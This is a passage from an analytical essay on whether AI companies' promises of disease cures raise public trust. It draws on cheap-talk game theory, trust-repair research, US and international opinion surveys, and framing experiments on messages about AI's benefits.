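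In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that cheap talk doesn't generally get the truth across, but that people should sometimes believe it. A lot depends on whether the two sides want the same thing. If a friend who is meeting you for dinner names a restaurant, you believe her because she gains nothing by sending you to the wrong one, but you learn nothing when a poker opponent tells you about his cards.

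Many real cases lie in between. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed speaker whose listener makes a decision that affects them both. In their model, the speaker gives only a rough range in which the truth lies. For example, an employee who wants a slightly longer deadline than her boss would like might say that a job will take "weeks", which is informative but conveniently vague.

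AI companies may be in a worse position than this employee, because a company wants the public to trust it whether or not it can cure anything. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* cover speakers who want the same reaction whatever the truth is. If promising a cure won a company more trust than keeping quiet, every company would promise one, including those with no hope of delivering. Listeners who understood this would learn nothing from the promise.

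In practice, companies probably have some reason not to promise cures they can't deliver. Most people dislike lying, and executives who mislead investors can end up in court. So an example can assume that companies able to deliver a cure make the promise slightly more often than companies that are not.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a firm can deliver a cure. Of 1,000 such firms, 300 can and 700 can't. If able firms promise a cure with probability 0.9 and unable firms with probability 0.8, then 270 able firms and 560 unable ones make the promise. Of these 830 firms, 270 are able, so hearing the promise should raise the listener's belief from 30% to about 33%.

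Now suppose the promised date arrives. An able firm has produced a cure by then with probability 0.2, since cures are hard to develop even for able firms. An unable firm has produced one by luck with probability 0.01. Each row of the table starts from the original 30%.

| What the listener observes | Able firms, out of 300 | Unable firms, out of 700 | Her belief that the firm is able |
|---|---|---|---|
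| The firm promises a cure | 270 | 560 | about 33% |
| A cure by the promised date | 60 | 7 | about 90% |
| No cure by the promised date | 240 | 693 | about 26% |

These probabilities are invented, and they concern only the firm's ability, not its benevolence or integrity. But the pattern would hold with quite different numbers, because a promise that nearly everyone would make is much weaker evidence than a result that hardly anyone could fake. Amodei's contrast between saying that AI will cure cancer and "actually curing cancer" is therefore sound, at least for ability.

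A missed date does little damage in the example because most able firms miss it too. The damage depends on how literally the listener took the date. If she believed that nine in ten able firms would succeed in time, only 30 of the 723 firms that failed would be able ones, and her belief that the firm is able would drop from 30% to about 4%. Words like "maybe" and "potentially" protect a company from such a drop, but they also give people less reason to be impressed by the promise.

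The same arithmetic shows when a promise would lower trust. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a listener thinks a firm has a 50% chance of being honest, and that 30% of honest firms and 60% of dishonest ones would promise to end cancer within a decade. When she hears the promise, her belief that the firm is honest should fall from 50% to 33%. The same promise can therefore slightly raise a company's reputation for ability while seriously damaging its reputation for integrity.

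### When the date passes

People seem to judge ability and integrity by different rules. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) draws on earlier research to explain why. Only competent people can perform excellently, but even they sometimes perform badly, so one success is good evidence of competence and people tend to excuse one failure. People judge honesty the opposite way. Dishonest people behave honestly whenever it suits them, so one honest act reveals little, but people take one theft as proof of dishonesty.

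How much a missed date damages trust therefore depends a great deal on whether people put it down to bad luck or deceit. The public may forgive AI companies that tried hard and found cancer harder to cure than they had thought, but if people decide that the executives never believed the date, a later success might not repair the damage.

The best response to a missed date depends on the same distinction. In two experiments, Kim and colleagues found that an apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was about competence, while a denial worked better when it was about integrity. Amodei's admission in August that AI companies had not yet delivered is closer to an apology than a denial. It should help with people who think the companies were too optimistic, but those who think the companies were lying could take it as a confession.

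Doubts about character may also limit how much a real cure would raise trust. In *When Does Competence Matter*, Zheng et al. (2023) used a version of the trust game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, who may return some of it. Across four experiments, they found that competence raised trust only if the other player also seemed to have a good character. This finding supports the OpenAI employee's comparison with the drug industry.

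People who doubt someone's morals may also doubt their ability. *'If Immoral Then Unable'* reports four experiments with 1,418 participants, in which people inferred a lack of ability from immoral behaviour. They were less inclined to infer bad character from incompetence. A company that people consider deceptive might therefore find it harder to convince them that it can cure disease.

### Is trust easier to lose than to win?

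The best-known argument that trust is fragile comes from *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993). Slovic pointed out that bad events, such as an accident or a manager being caught lying, tend to be definite, while good events are often vague. It is hard to say, for example, how many good events happen on a day when a nuclear plant runs safely. He also thought that people give bad news more weight than good news.

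To test this, Slovic and colleagues asked people how 45 pieces of news about a nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers. Some were good, such as careful record-keeping, and some were bad, such as falsified records. Eiser and White later reanalysed the answers on a scale from -7 to +7. On average, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07.

But many people already disliked nuclear power, so the bad news may have hit harder because it confirmed what they thought. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) found that the effect of news depended on how much people already trusted the industry. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) separated the two explanations in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Respondents with clear opinions,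 for or against, mostly interpreted events to fit those opinions, while undecided respondents still gave bad news more weight than good.

White and Eiser told people about the same 12 events in two industries. Bad news changed trust more than good news did when the events happened in nuclear power, but good news changed it more when they happened in the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. Slovic's asymmetry is therefore real, but strongest for industries people already dislike.

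AI companies start with little trust, so they should expect to be treated more like the nuclear plants in that experiment than like the drug makers. But a missed date may hurt them less than Slovic's argument first suggests. If cancer still exists in 2036, nothing will happen on any particular day to mark the failure, so it will be more like the uneventful day at the nuclear plant than like an accident, unless journalists or rivals turn it into an event. An AI accident, or an internal message showing that executives never believed their forecast, would be the kind of definite bad event Slovic had in mind.

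Eiser and White also compared single events with lasting policies. In one of their nuclear experiments, a good policy raised trust by 1.69 on a scale that went up to 3, while a single good event raised it by 0.83. The events were fairly ordinary compared with a cure for cancer, but the result still suggests that a binding commitment on who gets a drug and at what price could raise trust more than another announcement about the drug.

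### Promises that work without coming true

Even if promises of cures do little for public trust, companies have other reasons to make them, according to sociologists who study expectations. The sociologist Nik Brown argued in *Hope Against Hype* (2003) that high early hopes are a normal part of how new biomedical fields attract money and support, even though disappointment often follows. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), by Borup, Brown, Konrad and Van Lente, developed the idea, arguing that expectations help to create the future they describe by attracting investors, giving researchers a common direction and making a project seem legitimate.

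Suppose a company says that AI will cure Alzheimer's within ten years. Investors buy shares, biologists apply for jobs, drug companies sign partnerships and politicians hesitate to slow the company down. If the ten years pass without a cure, the promise has still helped the company build its laboratories and data centres, though patients were perhaps hoping for a treatment.

This complicates the worked example, which treated the chance of a cure as fixed. A promise that attracts billions of dollars and good scientists makes a cure more likely, so an executive can sincerely believe a forecast that would be hopeless if nobody else believed it. A promise can also draw money away from research that would have worked better, as Javorsky complains.

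The popularity of these promises among executives is therefore not evidence that they work on the public. A promise that persuades a few hundred investors and annoys millions of other people could still be worth making, at least for a while. The harm may not fall only on the company, because people who come to regard talk of AI cures as hype may also stop listening to cautious researchers with real results.

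### Warning and promising at once

Anthropic's founders promised possible cures and warned of biological weapons in the same letter. There is good reason to think such candour raises trust. A used-car dealer who volunteers that the heater is broken becomes more believable about the engine, because a dishonest dealer would usually have kept quiet about the heater. Researchers call a message that includes a drawback two-sided. Admitting the drawback hurts the speaker's interests, so the admission isn't what game theorists call "cheap talk".

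An AI company's warning that AI could be catastrophic is a less clear case. It is partly a boast, since only a very powerful technology could do so much harm. People who distrust AI companies may hear it as advertising, or as an attempt to get rules that would burden smaller rivals. Others will take it as honest, particularly if it seems likely to lose the company customers.

Even when people believe a warning, it can work against the promise. In Efendic and colleagues' replication, texts about high risks lowered perceived benefits by 1.01 points, more than texts about high benefits lowered perceived risks. A listener who hears about both cancer cures and bioweapons may therefore think less of the cures. The researchers had 192 British participants read about risks and benefits together, but left this group out of the analysis because its responses couldn't show how one affects the other.

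The closest evidence that openness increases trust comes from another of Eiser and White's nuclear experiments. Participants read about managers who had judged a danger correctly or incorrectly, and who had been open or secretive about it. When managers shut down the plant and warned residents because of what turned out to be a faulty alarm, trust in them rose, even more than when managers had been open about a real danger. Managers who ignored a real danger lost much less trust if they admitted it than if they covered it up. Eiser and White called the results preliminary and noted that the public would not tolerate false alarms indefinitely.

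Like these managers, AI companies that warn of danger are open about the risk, but the managers also shut down the plant. If a company describes a possible catastrophe and keeps building, people may ask why it doesn't stop. It may have a decent answer, for instance that less careful companies would take its place, but listeners have to accept that answer before the warning counts in the company's favour. Admitting that earlier promises have not come true is simpler and probably a safer way to gain credibility, because the company loses some prestige, the admission does not advertise the product, and anyone can check it.

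### What the evidence can check

Many of these mechanisms could operate at once, and some would cancel out. A small average effect would not prove that the promises leave everyone unmoved. But the theories do make different predictions about who should react, and to what:

- If the affect heuristic is at work, people who read about cures should rate AI as less risky than people who don't, even for risks that have nothing to do with medicine.
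- If listeners treat the promise as cheap talk, hearing it should hardly change their trust, while news of an actual treatment should change it noticeably.
- If people react to the motive, the same claim should do worse when it comes from an executive who is selling something than when it comes from an independent scientist. Ratings of the company's honesty should suffer more than ratings of its ability.
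- If prior attitudes matter most, a promise should please people who already like AI companies and do little for everyone else, or irritate them.
- If candour helps, adding a warning should make the speaker seem more honest. It need not make people more willing to let the company go ahead, so researchers have to measure the two separately.
- If Slovic is right about definite bad events, accidents and cover-ups should have damaged earlier technologies much more than promises that quietly failed to come true.

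## What surveys show about hopes for cures and trust in AI companies

Surveys can show how many people hope AI will cure diseases, and whether those same people trust the companies that promise cures. They can't settle which of the theories above is right, because pollsters don't control what people have heard.

The largest survey to cover both hopes for cures and trust in AI companies comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answers. For Anthropic's first Public Record, the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% included curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's. If everyone had chosen at random, about 18% would have picked each hope. Helping people with disabilities came second with 36%, and technological progress and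 an easier life tied for third with 23% each. Therapy and relief from loneliness were among the least popular.

People can choose a hope from a list without expecting it to come true. Someone with a sick parent might pick a cure for Alzheimer's first and still think it very unlikely.

Anthropic warns that the 48% who picked curing disease as a hope can't be compared with the 64% who worry that AI will take jobs, so these figures don't show that Americans are more fearful than hopeful. Respondents could pick only three hopes, but they could flag any number of 20 possible harms, and Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". If people had been free to pick every hope they shared, many more would probably have picked curing disease.

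Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use AI. Larger shares trusted state and local government (19%), the federal government (20%), international bodies (20%), and independent experts (43%).

Anthropic published the figures for hope and trust separately, but many people must hope for cures without expressing trust in AI companies. Even if all of the 15% who trust the companies put curing disease in their top three hopes, another 33% of Americans must have done so too. At least two-thirds of the people who rank cures among their highest hopes therefore do not say they trust AI companies to make these decisions, though some may be undecided.

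Anthropic's sponsorship is a bigger concern for the results on hopes than for the result on trust. A company that promises cures has an interest in finding that people want them, and Anthropic wrote the list of hopes, in which "curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's" sounds more vivid than "making technological progress". The trust figure is embarrassing for Anthropic, so there is less reason to suspect it. The survey's small sampling error doesn't account for bias from sponsorship or wording, or for the possibility that people who join an online panel are more comfortable with technology than other people.

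Anthropic also asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity. Respondents could again pick up to three answers, and they most often chose legal liability for AI companies that cause harm (47%) and putting safety ahead of growth (44%). Fewer chose independent watchdogs with real power (29%) or slowing development for safety (27%). These answers are mostly about controlling what the companies do, and a cure for cancer would not provide that control.

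### Medicine as the exception

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports much the same contrast in a survey of 1,330 US adults conducted between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Over the next ten years, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and discoveries, and 16% expected a negative one. For the country as a whole, only 17% expected a positive impact, and 42% expected a negative one. So at least about four in ten Americans expect AI to help medical research without expecting it to be good for the country overall.

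Democrats and Republicans were also equally likely to expect AI to help medical research, at 57% each, according to the full results in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They differed more on AI's effect on the country, with 21% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats optimistic.

The researchers ran a second wave between 16 June and 19 July with 1,320 people, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in the first. In it, 18% expected a positive impact on the country and 39% a negative one. Neither figure had clearly changed since the first wave, given a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

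The researchers did not repeat the question about medical research, so these surveys can't show whether hope for medicine rose or fell. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, the press release on the second wave, could mislead readers because it describes medical research as the one area that "remains" positive, when the 57% is from the spring. The researchers had combined seven areas from the first wave with six new ones from the second. Medical research was the only one of the 13 where more people expected good than harm, by 41 points. The next best was the effectiveness of government services, at minus 7, and the worst was personal privacy, at minus 63.

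By 2024, Americans were already more hopeful about AI's effect on medical care than about its effect on the country. In a Pew Research Center survey that year, cited by The Next Web (2026), 44% expected AI to have positive effects on medical care and 17% expected a positive effect on the country. Hassabis and Altman made their best-known promises in 2025, so those promises cannot have created this difference, although they may have helped to sustain it. People already had other reasons to link AI with medicine, such as years of news reports about software that reads scans.

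### From the laboratory to the patient

How hopeful Americans seem depends heavily on which part of medicine a pollster asks about. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults, taken in March 2026 as the first Annenberg wave was ending. It asked about health care rather than medical research, and opinion split almost evenly. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 adults that asked what role AI should play in developing new medicines. The detailed results (Pew Research Center, 2025) include a question about a patient who learns that AI recommended the promising treatment her doctor gave her.

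| Subject of the question | Favourable answers | Unfavourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Developing new medicines (Kennedy and colleagues) | 66% want AI to have at least a small role | 18% want it to have none |
| Medical research and discoveries (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 57% expect a positive impact | 16% expect a negative impact |
| Health care (Quinnipiac University) | 43% expect more good than harm | 45% expect more harm than good |
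| Mental health and well-being (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 17% expect a positive impact | 48% expect a negative impact |
| A treatment that AI recommended (Pew Research Center) | 13% would feel better about what the doctor told them | 45% would feel worse |

Differences in question format account for some of the spread in results. Annenberg let people answer that the good and harm would be equal, while Quinnipiac asked them to pick a side. But people clearly view AI less favorably as its use moves from laboratory research towards patient care. That makes sense if they rely on drug trials and regulators for protection, since these may not protect a patient from a bad recommendation.

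Quinnipiac also asked people to imagine that an AI tool had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted both AI and a human to read their scans, 14% wanted only a human, and 3% wanted only AI. A computer scientist at the university took this as a sign of distrust. The preference could equally be common sense, since two readers may catch different mistakes and respondents weren't asked to pay for the second one.

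*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of adults think it is extremely or very important for their doctor to tell them about any use of AI, and 56% want to know even if AI only schedules the appointment. While 21% are comfortable with the say they have over its use in their care, 63% would like more. Nearly half don't know whether their doctors have ever used it.

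People may be growing less open to AI in their own care. In a poll of 1,007 adults commissioned by Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), 42% were open to it, down from 52% in 2024. In the same poll, 51% said they had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a medical professional. People seem more willing to ask a chatbot themselves than to have a hospital use AI on them, perhaps because they can ignore the chatbot.

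Mental health stands out in the table because Amodei included mental illness among the diseases that would soon be "relics of the past". Respondents were probably thinking of chatbots and social media, not new psychiatric drugs. In another Pew report, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 36% think chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for depression, and 17% think they do more to help. Still, people mostly expect AI to make mental health worse, so an executive's promise to end mental illness is probably the part of the list they are least ready to believe.

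### A hope that people rarely bring up

Hope for cures is common, but it doesn't seem to be the first benefit of AI most people think of. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 25% of adults rated AI's benefits for society as high or very high, and 57% gave its risks the same rating. Pew asked 687 of the people who rated the benefits highly to give their main reason in their own words. Improvements to health, medicine or scientific research were mentioned by 13%, and efficiency by 41%. A fifth gave no answer, which lowers both figures a little.

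Even among people who are most positive about AI, few think of medicine first unless a pollster lists it. Their hope may be shallow, or the promises could still persuade them by reminding them of a benefit they value but rarely think about. Either way, few people are strongly enthusiastic. When the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 people how excited they were about AI's potential benefits in healthcare and medicine, 20% were "very excited", compared with 14% for productivity at work.

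Altman offered a possible cure for cancer as a reason to build enormous data centres, so support for local data centres is a practical test of whether people will accept something unpleasant in the hope of cures. In Annenberg's first wave, 57% expected AI to help medical research, but 21% supported new data centres in their area and 49% opposed them. By the summer, support had fallen to 14% and opposition had risen to 61%, the largest change on any AI question between the two waves. Frequent users of AI opposed local data centres almost as often as people who never used it (60% compared with 64%).

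People who oppose a data centre in their community may still want one built elsewhere. Quinnipiac's respondents who opposed a local data centre mostly cited electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), which would affect their town whether or not the data centre helped cure any disease. Widespread hope for medical progress has not been enough to make people welcome a data centre, though these findings do not prove that they would refuse one if they were sure it would cure cancer.

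### How little people trust the companies, and with what

Other polls also find low trust, though the numbers depend on who people are asked to trust and with what. In the latest poll in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans said they trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%. The question covered businesses in general, including banks and supermarkets as well as AI developers.

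Gallup's results also suggest that people's opinion of AI's abilities can improve without their overall view of AI improving. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who said AI gives worse medical advice than people do fell by five points, while the share who thought AI does more harm than good went from 40% to 39%, with a dip in between. If the better opinion of AI's medical advice improved people's overall view of AI, the effect was too small to show up here or was offset by something else.

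AI companies do not always come last in surveys of trust. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) scores each group by the share of people who trust it to use AI responsibly minus the share who distrust it. AI companies scored minus 14, better than large technology companies (minus 18), news organisations (minus 22) and the federal government. In Anthropic's survey, the federal government ranked above AI companies. The results probably differ because Anthropic asked who should make decisions about AI, while Morning Consult asked who would use it responsibly.

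In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 34% of respondents said they would trust their member of Congress's judgement on AI regulation over that of an AI company's chief executive, 26% chose the chief executive, and 40% weren't sure. An eight-point lead is a weak endorsement of Congress, which is itself unpopular. But the large share who weren't sure suggests that the public hasn't made up its mind against AI executives.

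Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative but less politicized than general and climate science*, asked Americans whether they saw scientists as credible, prudent, unbiased, willing to correct their mistakes, and beneficial to society. People thought less of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they saw AI scientists as less prudent. Many worried that AI research was having unintended consequences. Opinions of AI scientists also depended less on political party than opinions of climate scientists did.

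The study is about scientists who develop AI, not companies that sell it, and it doesn't test any promise. But it suggests why promising cures might not build trust. Many people already believe that AI will be beneficial in medicine, and a promise of cures gives them no evidence that anyone is being careful.

### Other countries

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, where people are unusually wary of AI. Concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked about it (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*).

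Trust in AI can differ widely between countries. In October 2025 Edelman, a public relations firm that advises companies on trust, surveyed at least 1,000 people in each of five countries. Edelman's *Familiarity Breeds Trust in AI* puts trust in AI at 87% in China, 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. *Why People Don't Trust AI and What to Do About It* cites Edelman's finding that 49% of Americans reject the growing use of AI and 17% embrace it, while in China 10% reject it and 54% embrace it.

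The companies that make the best-known promises of cures are mostly based in the United States, where trust is lowest of the five countries, but this is not good evidence that the promises caused the low trust. Brazil and China differ from the three richer countries in many ways, including recent economic growth, working conditions and experience with technology companies, and some people in China may be careful about what they tell a pollster. Edelman's question is also about AI in general and doesn't mention medicine or AI companies. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that, according to Edelman, trust in technology companies fell by three points worldwide going into 2026 but rose in a few countries, including China.

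These comparisons mainly show that American survey results may not hold in other countries. A promise to cure disease that Americans hear as a sales pitch could strike people in China as a national achievement, particularly if a Chinese company makes it.

### Why users trust AI companies more

People who use AI a lot tend to be more positive about it. In Anthropic's survey, about 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their private lives. These people trusted AI companies more than the general public did and were much less likely to want to slow or stop AI development. In the Washington AI Network's survey, daily users preferred a chief executive's judgement on regulation to that of their member of Congress, by 44% to 34%. In Annenberg's survey, 31% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to help medical research, compared with 52% of light users and 72%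 of heavy users.

Edelman concludes from such results that people come to trust AI fastest by using it. That may be true, but the results would be the same if using AI had no effect on trust.

People who use AI every day can be more likely to trust AI companies even if using AI has not changed anybody's mind. Suppose that 300 people out of 1,000 love new technology, and that half of them trust AI companies, compared with 10% of the other 700. Suppose also that 60% of the technology lovers use AI every day, compared with 20% of the others, and that within each group, daily users and other people are equally likely to trust the companies. Then 104 of the 320 daily users trust the companies (33%), compared with 116 of the 680 people who don't use AI daily (17%). These numbers are invented, but the difference in use is realistic. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of people who are more excited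 than concerned about AI use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who are more concerned.

Statisticians call this problem selection, and Anthropic's survey shows strong signs of it. Nearly two-thirds of its heaviest users said they try or adopt new technology early, compared with 30% of the public. They also trusted every institution in the survey more than the public did, including governments. Using a chatbot is unlikely to make people trust their state legislature more, so at least part of the difference probably arises because these people are more trusting in general.

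Trust may also lead to use, instead of resulting from it. A person who already trusts an AI company is more willing to give its chatbot her blood test results.

Researchers can remove some of these differences by comparing people who are otherwise similar. Annenberg found that users were still less negative than nonusers about AI's effect on the country after accounting for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. Those factors don't fully explain the gap, but enthusiasm for technology might, because Annenberg didn't account for it.

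Age differences also make it hard to believe that how often people use AI fully explains what they expect from it. In Annenberg's first wave, 43% of adults under 30 used AI many times a month or almost every day, compared with 31% of those aged 65 and over. Yet only 43% of the younger group expected AI to help medical research, compared with 63% of the older group. Older people have more reason to think about cancer and Alzheimer's, and less reason to fear for their careers, which are ending.

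Even if using AI does build trust, hearing promises of a cure may have a quite different effect. Annenberg examined how much people had heard about AI together with how much they used it, and only use was associated with a less negative outlook. This is the closest these surveys come to testing the effect of talk about AI, and it gives no sign that more talk makes people more hopeful. But it is a weak test, because someone who has heard "a great deal" about AI has heard about layoffs and fake videos as well as cures. Edelman's advice is consistent with this result. According to the summary of Edelman (2025), people would rather find out how good the technology is for themselves and from their peers than be told from the top.

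*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found that people with more trust in AI companies and in AI itself were less likely to support slowing AI down or banning some of its most advanced forms. This doesn't show that companies could reduce demands for a slowdown by promising cures to raise trust, since the study didn't measure promises. The link between trust and policy views could also run in reverse, because people who want AI development to continue have a reason to think well of those doing it. A third attitude, such as a belief that free markets work best, could also produce both the trust and the policy views.

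People who trust AI companies more do not necessarily want less regulation. In Anthropic's survey, 74% of the heaviest users wanted government involved in developing and regulating AI, about the same as the 71% of all Americans who did.

Repeated surveys offer a rough check on these claims. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026, found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Over the same period, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, although a small change in the question may explain some of that. Hassabis had also talked on television about the end of disease, and Altman had written about 10 gigawatts and cancer. If either chatbot use or such promises had a large positive effect on trust, we would expect confidence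 to have risen, unless bad news about AI cancelled out the effect.

Although the average held steady, lack of confidence fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Members of both parties were equally hopeful about medical research in Annenberg's survey, so promises of cures are unlikely to explain this divergence, and party politics is a much more likely reason.

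## Experiments on messages about the benefits of AI

Framing experiments can test the effects of messages in a way surveys can't, because researchers randomly assign what people read. These experiments show fairly consistently that good news about AI makes people more hopeful about the subject it covers. There is much less evidence that it makes them trust AI, and almost none about trust in AI companies.

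The most useful experiment would give some people a promise of cures from an AI company or its chief executive, give others the same promise from somebody with nothing to sell, and compare how much each group trusts the company afterwards. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a study. The existing experiments are indirect evidence because their messages came from researchers, scientists, journalists or fictional politicians.

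### What good news about AI changes

An early experiment by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found very little effect. In March 2020, they surveyed 1,936 American adults. Some read a single sentence saying that AI could make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity, and the rest read both sentences or neither. Participants then rated their support for AI from 0 to 4.

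Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read the frightening one, and 2.50 among those who read neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening groups was too large to put down to chance, so the hopeful sentence did not clearly raise support compared with reading neither. The hopeful and frightening groups differed by 0.17 standard deviations, which measure a difference against the usual spread of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 counts as small.

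Longer texts seem to have larger effects. In a survey of 3,165 Americans in May 2024, researchers gave one group a 426-word mock news article about how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another group read an article about the harm AI could do in the same areas, and a control group read only a short definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the hopeful article raised people's expectations of AI's effects in these areas by 0.40 points and their support for developing AI by 0.24. The alarming article lowered them by 0.80 and 0.67.

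People who read the hopeful article, which described better diagnoses and personalised treatment, liked AI more, but they supported federal regulation about as much as other participants did. The researchers had expected the article to reduce that support. This matters for companies that hope medical progress will bring them lighter regulation. The article also had no clear effect on people's trust in science, or on their view that scientists should understand AI's problems before releasing more of it.

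The alarming article raised support for regulation by 0.21 points and lowered trust in science by 0.22. Its larger effects look like Slovic's asymmetry between bad and good news, but the alarming article may simply have been more vivid. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of medical news, because health care was one of several subjects in each article. The researchers did not ask about trust in AI companies.

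A message about one benefit of AI can have a large effect on opinions about that benefit but hardly any on opinions about AI in general. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave each of 2,142 Americans a paragraph about how AI could save energy in buildings, a paragraph about how much electricity AI uses, or no text. Participants then rated AI's likely impact on the environment and on humanity from -100 to 100. The paragraph about saving energy raised the environment rating by 20.5 points, and the one about electricity use lowered it by 29.4. The paragraph about saving energy raised the humanity rating by only 1.8 points, which could easily be chance, while the one about electricity use lowered it by 10.5.

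If medical promises work the same way, a promise about cancer might persuade people that AI will help with cancer without making them feel better about AI as a whole. That would fit the Annenberg surveys, in which most Americans expected AI to help medical research and few expected it to be good for the country.

Brodeur and colleagues state in their summary that positive messages lowered support for regulating AI companies, but the evidence for this is weak. Support fell by 4.2 points on the 200-point scale. If the messages had no effect, a fall this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold even on a lenient test that looks only for a fall. Negative messages raised support for regulation by 5.4 points, which passed the same test. Together with the May 2024 result, this suggests that positive messages about AI do little to reduce support for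 regulation.

### Trust in a medical chatbot

Two German experiments measured trust in AI directly, and one of them used a medical article. Both research teams registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a favourable result. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 people a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors had. One version emphasised progress and benefits to society, and the other uncertainty, possible harm and the question of who would be accountable.

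The main result is that trust was 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale after the progress version, but this holds only for the third of participants who read a plain description of the chatbot. The researchers also varied this description, telling some readers that the chatbot was warm and empathetic and others that it was precise and objective. The progress version raised trust by about 0.03 points with the warm chatbot and lowered it by about 0.05 with the precise one. The average effect across all three descriptions is roughly 0.14 points, or about a tenth of a standard deviation.

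Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that the extra descriptions reassured people who had read about risks, which left less room for the good news to raise trust. That is plausible, but the experiment had no group that read a neutral article, so it cannot show whether the progress version raised trust or the risk version lowered it.

People's existing relationship with AI predicted their trust much better. The researchers combined participants' attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and use of it into a single index, and participants who scored one point higher trusted the chatbot 0.76 points more. But participants with higher scores responded to the two versions of the article much as others did, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that promises mainly please people who already like AI.

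In the other German experiment, 868 people read either a hopeful or a worrying article about AI and labour shortages, and then used a chatbot to learn about connections between brains and computers. Those who read the hopeful article trusted the chatbot 0.11 points more, a difference that could easily be chance. The hopeful article did make people less afraid, which seems to have raised their trust slightly, by about 0.05 points. The article may have had little effect because people who can try a chatbot for themselves care less about what an article claimed, or because the article and the conversation were about different things.

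*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports an American experiment from spring 2024 in which 1,491 people from a nationally representative panel read short texts about scientific advances. Half read about an AI system that detects cervical cancer in images, and the other half about a possible mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer. Participants then rated their trust in the advance they had read about, and those who read about the AI system gave ratings 0.23 standard deviations lower.

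This gap was far smaller than the gaps for the experiment's other topics. People trusted AI language software 0.75 standard deviations less than research on how babies learn language, and trusted AI companions 1.22 standard deviations less than research on the brain chemistry of love. Again, people seem to be least suspicious of AI in medicine.

The two texts differed in more than whether they mentioned AI. One was about detecting a disease and the other about treating one, so the gap in trust may not be due to the mention of AI. Nikolova and Angrisani found that differences in excitement accounted for about half of the gap, and a new treatment may be more exciting than a better screening test. If so, a promise that AI will *cure* cancer might do better than their cervical cancer text. The gap was concentrated among women, at about 0.35 standard deviations compared with 0.03 among men, though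 the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

All participants in the experiment read medical news and rated each advance rather than AI in general. The experiment therefore can't show whether reading about cancer detection changed their trust in AI, let alone in any company.

### How people describe AI to others

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports tests of many more messages, though none promises cures. FrameWorks is an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues. Of the 8,255 people in its research, 7,867 took part in three rounds of survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. Each participant answered questions, either after reading one of 32 short messages, mostly about bias in AI and the people who build it, or without reading a message.

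The effects were modest. Explaining that humans work on AI at every stage lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% to 6%. In the charts that support the recommendations, the largest change on any question was about 7%. With 32 messages, one or two would probably reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level on any given question even if none of them worked, so a single significant result isn't strong evidence that a message works.

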